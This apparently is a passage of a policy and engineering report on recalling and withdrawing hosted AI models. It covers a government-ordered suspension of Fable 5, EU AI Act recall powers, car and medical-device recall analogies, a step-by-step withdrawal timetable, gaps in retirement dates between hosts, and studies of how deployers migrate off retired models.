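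If Anthropic was right about the facts, Fable 5 would have stayed online under this scheme while engineers patched it. If Sacks was right, the agency could have issued an emergency order and taken 30 days to justify it, longer than the actual suspension lasted. The outcome would depend heavily on what the reviewers found in the first 72 hours, so their expertise would matter at least as much as the list of remedies. Rasser says CAISI, which would form the core of the agency, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. By one estimate, a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

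Critics expect industry or politicians to gain control of such an agency. Rasser answers that the existing process already had this weakness, because it began with one company's private report to a cabinet secretary. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, unclassified findings and competing outside evaluators would reduce the risk. They would also leave a public record that outsiders could use to judge whether the agency treated rival developers alike.

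The order also cut off allied governments that had no part in the dispute and were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published by Just Security, contrasts the order with a national security memorandum from the week before, which required US agencies to ensure that no supplier could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. After the cutoff, several European politicians concluded that their countries needed AI that Washington could not switch off.

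### What European authorities can order

The EU's AI Act gives national authorities powers over AI systems and the European Commission powers over general-purpose models. It also requires some companies to act without waiting for an order.

| Provision | Who acts | What it allows or requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | The provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring | If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
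| Article 79 | A national authority | If a system poses a risk and breaks the Act, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce its risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Since 2 August 2026 |

Article 20 was due to apply in August 2026, but the July amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the article cannot yet have required any provider to withdraw such a system. The delay also limits Article 79 for now. A national authority can already act against a system that uses a banned practice, such as social scoring, but a badly tested hiring tool cannot break the high-risk rules until they apply in December 2027. It may still break employment or data-protection law before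 then.

If a company ignores an order under Article 79, the national authority can ban the system from its national market and notify the other member states. If neither they nor the Commission object within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other states must take similar action. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office supervisory powers over chatbots such as ChatGPT, where one company provides both the system and the model.

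Article 93 comes closest to the American order. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. It can fine a provider that refuses a request. The provider has procedural rights that Anthropic lacked. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to challenge the decision, and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond.

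Ten working days would be far too long if attackers were already using a severe jailbreak, so EU law allows the Commission to act sooner in urgent cases. It would still have to give its reasons in writing. In the Fable 5 case, written reasons would have let Anthropic and outside experts check the evidence during the suspension. An EU order would also be easier for a developer to comply with, because it would apply to a market rather than to people of particular nationalities. A host can estimate a user's location from their internet address but cannot use it to determine their citizenship.

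At the end of March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and kept it running elsewhere. In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after giving users more information and control over their data and adding an age check. The suspension lasted longer than Fable 5's, but for much of it OpenAI and its users knew the conditions for ending it.

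### How car and medical-device recalls work

Regulators of cars and medical devices already have procedures for faulty software. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, identify the affected vehicles, repair them free of charge and report on its progress. The repair can be a software update. In December 2025, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's remedy was to update the software, not to withdraw the cars permanently.

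A recall can begin before a remedy exists. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one of the two recalls in November 2026 still had no fix. Such a recall records the fault and identifies the affected vehicles for the regulator, but it does not make them safe, so the company may also need to limit their use while engineers work on a repair.

California placed a partial restriction on Waymo on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. A week later, Fortune reported that its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets. The restriction covered the type of road where the problem had appeared, and most of the service continued. A comparable order for Fable 5 would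 have blocked its use for cybersecurity but allowed uses such as translation and accounting.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of the devices, about 6%, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, which may help to explain why their faults appeared so soon.

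The 6% is not a failure rate for medical AI. Some recalls concerned physical hazards rather than the AI software, and companies that monitor their devices carefully may report more faults. An FDA recall can also mean correcting a device while doctors continue to use it. The study was possible because the FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices and a database of recalls. Nobody could calculate a comparable figure for general-purpose models, because there is no complete list of the products that use them and no common rule for what counts as a recall.

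### What general-purpose models lack

| | Cars | Medical devices | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a defect | A fault that creates an unreasonable risk to safety | A device that breaks the rules on safety, performance or labelling | No agreed definition, so developers choose their own triggers |
| Register of units | An identification number for every vehicle | Serial or batch numbers, with a standard identifier for most devices | Names for snapshots, but no public register of the products that use them |
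| Proof of remedy | Reports to the regulator on how many vehicles the maker has repaired | Checks that customers received the notice and acted on it, before the FDA closes the recall | Mostly the developer's own account of its tests |

A defect is easier to define when a product has a specific purpose. A glucose monitor that gives the wrong reading has failed, whatever its owner does next. Fable 5 has no single purpose, and the same reply about a software flaw may help one person repair a system and another attack it. That is partly why Anthropic and the government could disagree about whether the same output showed that anything had gone wrong. Regulators could begin by defining defects more narrowly, for example as a safeguard's failure to block a listed kind of request more often than the developer said it would.

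For hosted models, the register is useful for warning deployers rather than for making repairs. A carmaker needs it to find vehicles and repair them, but Anthropic could install its new classifier for all of Fable 5's users without knowing what they had built. Without a warning, a hospital that reaches a model through a software supplier may learn of an order only when its software stops working. Developers could require suppliers to record which snapshot each product uses and to pass on safety notices. These records need not be public, provided a regulator can see them in an emergency.

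Proof of remedy is the hardest of the three to copy, because counting installed updates shows only that users have the new software, and the regulator also needs evidence that it works. For a jailbreak, outside testers could prepare several hundred variations of the reported technique without showing them to the developer. If none of 300 randomly chosen variations succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate for variations of that kind at about 1%. The testers should also send the repaired model ordinary coding requests to measure how much useful work the fix blocks. If the Commerce Department had set a test like this on 12 June, Anthropic would have known what it had to achieve, and its customers could have better estimated how long they would be without the model.

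## Taking a hosted model out of service

To withdraw a hosted model, engineers have to disable it everywhere it runs. Turning off one name is rarely enough, because the same snapshot may run under several names, on several hosts and in jobs that customers queued hours earlier. Even an order that takes effect immediately takes time to carry out. Anthropic posted the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its status page at 8:50 pm Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the US government's letter arrived, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

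### The steps in order

Several of these steps can overlap if different people handle them. Nobody should delay the quick limit in order to finish copying logs.

| Step | Purpose | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop further changes | Keep the system still while people work on it | A scheduled release or automatic prompt update still goes live |
| 2. Save the weights, prompts, filters, settings and logs | Allow people to reproduce the fault later | A colleague cannot reproduce a known bad reply from the saved copy |
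| 3. Apply a quick limit | Reduce the harm while the team prepares a replacement | The harmful output continues |
| 4. Choose a fallback model and test it | Avoid replacing one fault with another | Requests that exposed the fault expose it again, or tools return errors |
| 5. Move traffic in stages | Find problems while they affect few users | Errors, delays or complaints rise among the users who have moved |
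| 6. Clear the remaining work | Stop the model from acting through old sessions, queues and copies | A queued job starts on the withdrawn snapshot |
| 7. Tell partner hosts | Remove the model where the developer does not control it | A host has confirmed the removal, but a test request still gets a reply |
| 8. Confirm that no traffic remains | Check that the withdrawal is complete | Logs, bills or test requests show a new reply from the snapshot |

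The freeze in step 1 should also pause the automatic deletion of logs, as far as privacy law and contracts allow. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to Copilot, its coding assistant, it told customers that Anthropic would keep their prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days and then delete them. If a fault began 25 days before anyone noticed it, the earliest evidence would start to disappear five days after the discovery. Copilot's other Claude models ran under an agreement to retain no such data, so anyone investigating a fault in those models would have to rely on customers' own records or recreate the failing requests.

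A good quick limit has an effect that engineers can check. Halving each user's prompt limit will roughly halve the harm at best, and the difference may take days to see. If the harm comes from a tool, turning the tool off can stop it completely, and engineers can see at once from the logs whether anything still uses it. Exemptions need separate checks. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company caps everyone's prompts except those of pre-approved customers such as emergency services. Those customers would keep receiving any faulty output at the full rate.

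The natural fallback is the most recent snapshot from before the fault appeared. If nobody knows when that was, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing one or more earlier versions as well. The fallback also needs enough computing capacity for the extra traffic, which a load test can check beforehand. IsDown, which collects companies' status notices, recorded elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8 about 73 minutes after the notice that Fable 5 was suspended. Many Fable 5 users had probably switched to Opus 4.8, but the log doesn't include a cause, and Opus 4.8 had had similar errors on 8 June.

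### Sessions, queues and copies

After new requests have moved to the fallback, the withdrawn snapshot may still be working on old ones. Conversations in progress are a particular problem because the fallback would receive the faulty model's earlier replies and might imitate them. For a severe fault, it is safer to end the session and ask the user to start again. Carrying over a summary helps only if the faulty model did not write it.

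Customers may also have large batch jobs queued to run overnight. The developer should hold these jobs rather than delete them, so that customers can choose another model. It should also clear any stored replies that its servers reuse for repeated questions, or users could keep receiving them after the model is off. Deployers are responsible for finding and correcting any replies they have saved in their own products.

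Fine-tuned versions often have their own names and need to be switched off separately. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, customers can keep using their customised models, and create new deployments of them, during the notice period before a planned retirement. In an urgent withdrawal, each of those deployments could keep running with the fault.

Developers easily overlook their own use of a model, for example to grade another model's answers. A model can also remain in one part of a large product after it is removed from the rest. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced that GPT-5.2 had been removed from most of Copilot on 5 June but remained available in code review. GitHub planned and disclosed that exception, but if a company forgot a similar one during an emergency, the faulty model would keep reviewing customers' code.

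To confirm the removal, someone should send a test request under each of the model's names, on every host and in every region. Anthropic's API answers a request for a retired model with a "not found" error, and its customers can export their usage by model and API key to find the programs that still call it. Failed requests may continue for weeks, because some customers will be slow to update their software. These requests are harmless, but each one identifies a customer who needs help. Any successful reply means the withdrawal is incomplete. The alarm for such replies should stay on for at least a month, because a program that runs monthly could be the first to receive one.

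### Gaps between hosts

Different hosts can retire the same model months apart. All the gaps below come from planned retirements, where nobody had asked for a quick removal. Abraham and Bucknall reported the gaps for Claude 3 Haiku (143 days) and Cohere's model. The other dates come from Anthropic, AWS and Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

| Model | End on the developer's own service | End date on another host | Gap |
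|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Google Cloud, 23 August 2026 | 125 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Amazon Bedrock in 11 regions, 10 September 2026 | 143 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | Amazon Bedrock in central Canada, 27 November 2026 | 221 days |
| Cohere command-r-03-2024 | 15 September 2025 | Amazon Bedrock, 19 August 2026 | 338 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Amazon Bedrock, 8 April 2027 | 129 days |

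The 143-day gap between the two retirement dates is due entirely to notice periods. Anthropic announced Claude 3 Haiku's retirement on 19 February and gave 60 days' notice. AWS began its notice period 19 days later and gave six months, or 184 days. The gap is therefore 19 + 184 − 60 = 143 days. Because it results from AWS's promise to keep the model available, it can't be used to estimate how quickly AWS could turn the model off.

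The Fable 5 suspension is better evidence of that speed. On 12 June AWS posted a notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway passes requests to AI models, did not post a notice that Fable 5 requests were failing until 08:25 UTC on 13 June, more than seven hours after Anthropic's own notice. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) lists the incident as resolved on 15 June, although Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Customers should therefore test the model themselves instead of relying on a status label.

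A developer cannot use a retirement schedule for an urgent withdrawal. Its contract with each host should require the host to act on an emergency request at any hour, and both companies should keep a list of the model's names, regions and customised versions. O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to take particular care with partners that hold the weights, because developers then depend on those partners to stop the model.

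Some hosting terms allow for emergencies. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, generally provides for six months' or 45 days' notice. But for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS follows OpenAI's terms, including their exceptions for safety or compliance. AWS also permits private arrangements that keep a model available to particular customers after its end date, so an emergency request has to cover those customers explicitly.

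### A timetable for the first 24 hours

Suppose an AI assistant sends routine emails for its users. In about one session in 10,000, a new snapshot emails confidential files to the wrong person. Users start 100,000 sessions an hour through an alias, and some deployers request the snapshot by its full name. At 9 am the response team reproduces the fault, and the person on call, who leads the response, orders a rollback.

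| Time | Who acts | Action | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | Release engineer | Freezes releases, alias changes and log deletion | The system rejects a trial change |
| 9:15–9:30 | Operations engineer | Turns off sending, so that the assistant only saves drafts | Requests that exposed the fault produce no outgoing email |
| 9:30–10:00 | Evidence keeper and partner contact | One saves the system; the other asks hosts to turn off sending and warns deployers of the 21:00 shutdown | A second engineer reproduces the fault from the saved copy, and every host confirms that sending is off |
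| 10:00–13:00 | Test lead | Tests the earlier snapshot on the failing requests, with every tool and at full load | No misdirected files, tool errors or unusual delays |
| 13:00–18:00 | Operations engineer | Moves 1% of new sessions for one hour, 10% for two hours, then 50% for two hours | Error rates stay normal at each stage |
| 18:00–21:00 | Operations engineer | Moves all new sessions, ends old ones, holds queued jobs, and turns off fine-tuned and internal versions | No work remains on the withdrawn snapshot |
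| 21:00 | Operations engineer and partner contact | Turn off the snapshot under its full name on every host | Test requests fail under every name and in every region |
| 21:00–9:00 | Night lead | Watches for replies, including from overnight jobs | Twelve hours pass without a reply |

A small company can give one person several of these roles, but nobody should check their own work. The timetable is ambitious for a very large service, because OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours.

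Deployers that call the snapshot by its full name get an error after 21:00 unless they have agreed to an automatic fallback. Some will have chosen that version after careful testing, and silently sending their requests to another model would invalidate their results.

Between 9:00 and 18:00, users start about 779,000 sessions on the faulty snapshot through the alias. If the limit works from 9:30, only the first 50,000 sessions can send misdirected files, and about five will. If the limit does nothing and nobody notices, about 78 sessions will send misdirected files. Shutting the model down at 9:30 would guard against the limit failing, but would stop about 350,000 sessions before the fallback was ready at 13:00.

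Staged removal is therefore reasonable only while the limit holds. The person on call should order an immediate shutdown if any of the following happens:

- The withdrawn snapshot sends even one email after 9:30.
- The team finds another severe fault that the limit does not cover.
- A government order requires all access to stop.
- The move is still incomplete at 21:00.

Any host that cannot confirm by 10:00 that sending is off should shut the snapshot down without waiting for the others. In an immediate shutdown, the operations engineer turns the snapshot off under every name and ends all its sessions. Users get the fallback if it has passed its tests, and an error message otherwise. A fallback that fails its tests is not in itself a reason for shutdown, so the limited snapshot can keep saving drafts while the team tries an older version, but the 21:00 deadline still applies.

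### How a removal goes wrong

An alias may still point to the withdrawn snapshot after engineers think they have redirected it. A service can have separate aliases for different regions or products, and a rule that automatically selects the newest version could switch an alias back to the withdrawn snapshot. Outsiders will often be unable to spot the mistake. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine companies publish a central list of which snapshot each alias uses. Engineers should remove the withdrawn snapshot from the list of versions that an alias may select, then check every alias from outside the company's network.

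The fallback can also have the same fault, especially if the cause is a shared system prompt or filter. Restoring older weights would not have fixed Grok in July 2025 because the fault was in its instructions. A small first stage is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. In the email example, even if the earlier snapshot were equally faulty, the 1,000 sessions in the 1% stage would have only about a 10% chance of producing a misdirected file. The 20,000 sessions in the 10% stage would have about an 86% chance, but by then the fault would be reaching users again. So before any traffic moves, the test lead repeats the requests that exposed the fault.

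Even a sound fallback may not work with the software around it. Under older versions of Anthropic's API, Claude Opus 4.6 accepts a "temperature" setting, which controls how varied its replies are. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects any non-default value, so a product that sets one would get errors when its requests moved from 4.6 to 4.8. Going back to an earlier version carries a similar risk, because engineers may have changed other parts of the system to suit the newer one.

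#### Knight Capital's rollback

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital made a software failure worse by removing its newest code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had forgotten to copy new trading code to one of eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to certain orders, that had once started a program Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the flag started this old program, which kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders.

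While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still arrived with the flag, so the old program began running on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

Knight had restored the old code, but the flag still had its new meaning. An AI developer could make the same mistake by bringing back an earlier model while keeping a newer system prompt and newer tools. The developer should restore the whole configuration it last tested, or test the new combination before using it.

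The SEC also found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the old program, but staff did not generally read such messages.

#### Practising the shutdown

A shutdown switch that nobody has used may fail because a password has expired or a new host is missing from the list of hosts. A planned retirement is an easy opportunity to practise, since the developer can run the emergency procedure on the final day and measure how long it takes for the last reply to stop. The developer should also rehearse at night, without the engineer who wrote the instructions.

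The team must return everything to normal after each exercise. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test using artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million.

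## What happens to products and people that depend on the model

When a host turns a model off, every product that still calls it starts to fail. Someone then has to notice, choose another model and change the software. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how many open-source projects switched models before the shutdown date and how many switched after it. The providers had announced these retirements in advance, so a withdrawal for safety reasons would probably catch even more deployers unprepared.

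### How late the changes came

Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes, each with a short message) that mentioned a retired model along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down, so Kim could compare the dates of the change and the shutdown.

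In the raw data, 72% of those 3,933 commits came after the shutdown. But many were false matches, such as a project updating a list of models. Two people independently read a sample of 300 commits, and both judged only 62% to be genuine moves away from a retired model. False matches were more common before shutdown, so the 72% figure understates how often developers switched late.

Suppose a search finds 100 commits before a shutdown, half of them genuine, and 200 after it, 80% of them genuine. The share made after the shutdown is 200 out of 300, or 67%, for all commits, but 160 out of 210, or 76%, for genuine ones. Kim corrected each group of commits this way, which raised the estimated share from 72% to 82%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 84%.

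Kim's readers classed only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a live product. They classed 45% as planned changes whose messages mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Late changes made up 82% of genuine migrations, so roughly a third of all genuine migrations were late repairs. The true share could be higher, because some programmers don't mention the fault in their commit message.

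Only 9% of the late changes came within a week after the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. In the 85 repositories that went through at least two retirements, 73% of changes were late both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

Kim could find only projects whose commit messages named the old model, so the study misses those that switched without mentioning it and those that never switched. GitHub also limits the number of search results, so the study undercounts in busy months. It also covers only public code, and a bank with paid engineers on call may react faster than a volunteer with a hobby project.

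### How much notice helps

Kim found that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, after notice periods of 60 to 114 days. The share was 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. It was only 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, an older service for building chatbots, which had a year's notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice period lowers the odds of a late migration by about 60%.

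That result depends heavily on the Assistants API. Developers had to rewrite code to replace it, not just change a name, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. In Kim's breakdown, the raw late shares average 89% for the six Anthropic retirements and 77% for the five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice. One of those five, GPT-4's vision preview, reached 97% despite six months' notice. Six months' notice may help, but much less than the contrast between 89% and 13% suggests. Differences between the two companies' customers could also explain part of the gap.

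A firm retirement date also seems to affect when projects switch models. Google publishes the earliest date on which it might retire a model, and in March 2026 it postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June. Projects moved off the model at a fairly steady 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. After three of Anthropic's retirements, by contrast, weekly fixes jumped to 25 times their earlier level.

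The usual notice varies widely between companies. The periods below are from the retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the cloud host DigitalOcean.

| Company | Usual notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews | Shorter for safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None listed, but Fable 5 went offline on the day of the government's order |
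| Microsoft | A retirement date set at launch, 18 months ahead, for generally available models | Shorter for security or compliance |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | May follow the developer's own schedule for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic |

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety required a faster retirement. By November, OpenAI had dropped that sentence but kept the exception allowing faster retirements for safety. Even a planned retirement can come at a bad time. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the last weeks of OpenAI's three-month notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 fall over Christmas and New Year.

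### Speed against continuity

Deployers had no useful warning before Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5. aicentral's *Grounded* reports that within hours of the government's order, requests to the model were returning errors directing users to Claude Opus 4.8. People using Anthropic's own apps fared better than companies that had built on its API. New sessions in the apps moved to another Claude model, while open sessions and API requests failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

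The damage was probably limited because Fable 5 was three days old. According to *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, most large companies had not yet built it into anything important. Suspending a model that had had customers for a year would do more damage. If those customers reacted at the pace of the late changes in Kim's study, fewer than 27% would have switched by the end of an 18-day suspension. They would probably move faster, since a worldwide shutdown makes the news, but many products would still be broken when the model came back.

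Giving notice reduces this disruption, but the harm continues during the notice period. The faulty model in the earlier comparison of responses gave 50 harmful replies a day, so 60 days' notice would allow 3,000 more. If most deployers missed the date anyway, as they did with Anthropic's planned retirements, the delay would prevent little disruption. For a severe fault, the developer should restrict or remove the model at once and accept the disruption. The normal notice period is reasonable for a mild fault, such as a tendency to ramble.

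Some deployers may need an exception. If a model is withdrawn because it helps with cyberattacks, a hospital that uses it only to translate discharge letters adds little to that risk, and losing the tool overnight could harm patients. The developer could let the hospital keep using the model for a few days, with code and security requests blocked. It should agree on such exceptions with critical users before any incident, because there will be little time to assess them during one.

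Providers can also make their warnings harder to miss. Kim found that some developers first learned of a retirement from an error message, and notes that a warning email doesn't help if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. Kim suggests putting the warning in the model's API responses and in software logs, where the team running the product is more likely to see it.

### Finding every use of the model

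A deployer should start by listing every place where it uses a model and naming a person responsible for each. Usage records exported from the provider are a good first source. Engineers should then search the code. In Kim's study, 94% of migrations changed source code, which suggests that developers had written the model's name directly into the program. In 26% of cases, they had to change three or more files. Keeping the name in a single setting makes switching models a one-line change, at least for a simple product.

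Searching the code can miss models that staff chose from a menu. Website plug-ins often save that choice in a database, so Digital Matters recommends searching the database too.

Models inside products bought from suppliers are harder to find. The automation company Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. But many suppliers don't tell customers which models they use. Forrester advises companies to ask for a bill of materials (a list of a product's components) that includes AI models. The contract should also require the supplier to announce model changes and have its own tested fallback.

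Deployers need to check the list regularly against retirement dates. OpenAI publishes a shutdown date for each model in a form that software can read, so a deployer can run the check every night and block new releases that use a model with less than, say, 90 days left. The check won't catch an emergency withdrawal, but the list will show immediately which products the withdrawal affects.

### Keeping a tested fallback

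Choosing a replacement takes longer than changing a name. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for customer-service staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Eleven candidate models had passed the company's checks on matters such as privacy, licensing and cost. The team then eliminated candidates in stages:

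1. Two models could not reliably produce the structured format that the rest of the software needed. A third had the same problem until the team added examples to its prompt.
2. Three models were not clearly better than the old one at answering correctly.
3. One model was too slow.

None of the five remaining models met every need at an acceptable price, so the team chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers needed to process files.

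The team also had to allow for mistakes by its automated judge. On the company's own questions, the judge accepted about 90% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. A judge like that shrinks any real difference between two models:

measured difference = (0.905 − 0.375) × true difference ≈ 0.53 × true difference

A model that was truly 10 percentage points better would seem only about 5 points better. Casey and colleagues corrected for this and for their small samples, then compared ranges instead of single scores. They also counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because a confident mistake does more damage in a customer-service call.

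None of this is practical during an emergency, so the deployer should test the fallback in advance and again whenever either model changes. A fallback from the same developer usually needs the fewest changes, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available when Fable 5 went offline. But two models from one developer may share a fault, and a government order could cover both, so the deployer should also consider a second fallback from another company. Forrester argues that replacing a US supplier with a foreign one only exchanges one government's control for another's, and recommends being able to move between several suppliers.

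Software that can route requests to several providers is useful only if someone acts in time. In Kim's study, projects that already had such software were late in 70% of cases, compared with 72% for those without it.

### Making failures visible

The most worrying failures in Kim's sample were those the product hid from its users or its owner, which occurred in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 5% to 13%. Some programs returned an empty result or an apologetic chat message, and one app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

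These programs were usually working as their programmers intended. Their code caught any error from the model and substituted something harmless, so that a brief network fault wouldn't crash the product. When the model was withdrawn, the same code hid the problem, in one case for weeks. In a medical or financial product, a plausible default answer could be worse than a crash because people would act on it.

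Unlike a temporary fault, a "model not found" error should immediately alert the person on call, and users should see that the function is unavailable. Monitoring the model's answers also helps. If a claims assistant that normally rejects 10% of claims suddenly rejects all of them, someone should investigate even if the software has reported no errors. The deployer can test its alarms by blocking the model in a copy of the system and timing how long a person takes to find out.

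### Testing again after the switch

A newer model with a better average score can still be worse at some of a product's tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test questions 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test.

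Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.3%. These shares may be lower for routine work, because the researchers picked difficult benchmarks on which the models sometimes failed. Still, a deployer cannot know in advance whether the successor will do worse on its own tasks. The successor may also differ in other ways, as the bias measurements described earlier showed.

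Formatting was a particular problem. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when marking ignored small differences in format. A person reading the replies might not notice any change, but a program that expects exactly three lines of text could stop working.

Trying each task once on the old and new models is a weak test. If the old model succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 60%, there is only a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.4) that the old model succeeds and the new one fails in a single attempt with each. Important tasks need repeated runs on both models.

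After a sudden withdrawal, however, deployers can no longer run the old model. They should save a set of typical requests and the model's replies while it is still available, as far as privacy rules allow. As of October 2026, a request on OpenAI's developer forum for archived outputs and logs from an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had received no replies.

### How much work a switch takes

The size of the change depends mostly on how closely the product is tied to the model. Kim reports these medians:

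| Kind of product | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the replies | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents before answering | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 62 commits. Among the migrations that Kim's readers confirmed as genuine, the three more complex kinds of product had medians between 224 and 411 added lines. Line counts also leave out the time spent on testing, which may be most of the work even for a six-line change. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation suite.

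Fine-tuned models are expensive to replace because the fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. Some customers can't repeat it with the same provider. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining self-service customers on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4o mini and the versions built on it. A deployer with a fine-tuned model should keep its training data and test at least one alternative that needs no fine-tuning, even if the results are somewhat worse.

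### People attached to a model

Some users feel the loss of a model personally. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work. In the same announcement, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove the model again on 13 February. It said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, a share that Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people.

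*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 6,270 accounts, between August 2025 and March 2026. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts with enough text to classify, 22,879 gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The most common reasons were trust or a continuing relationship with the model (37% of those posts), its style and the quality of its replies (31%), and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%).

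In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they asked for access to the model, in about 12% for a fairer transition, such as longer notice, and in only 1% for compensation or a similar remedy.

These figures describe campaigners, not GPT-4o's users in general. People who were content to switch had little reason to use the hashtag. The average account posted about ten times, so a small number of very active people may account for much of the total. One person checked the sorting by reclassifying 200 posts by reason, and agreed moderately to substantially with the majority label from five language models, but Wu had not yet run the same checks on the demands. The study did not measure distress, so it can't show how much harm the removal did.

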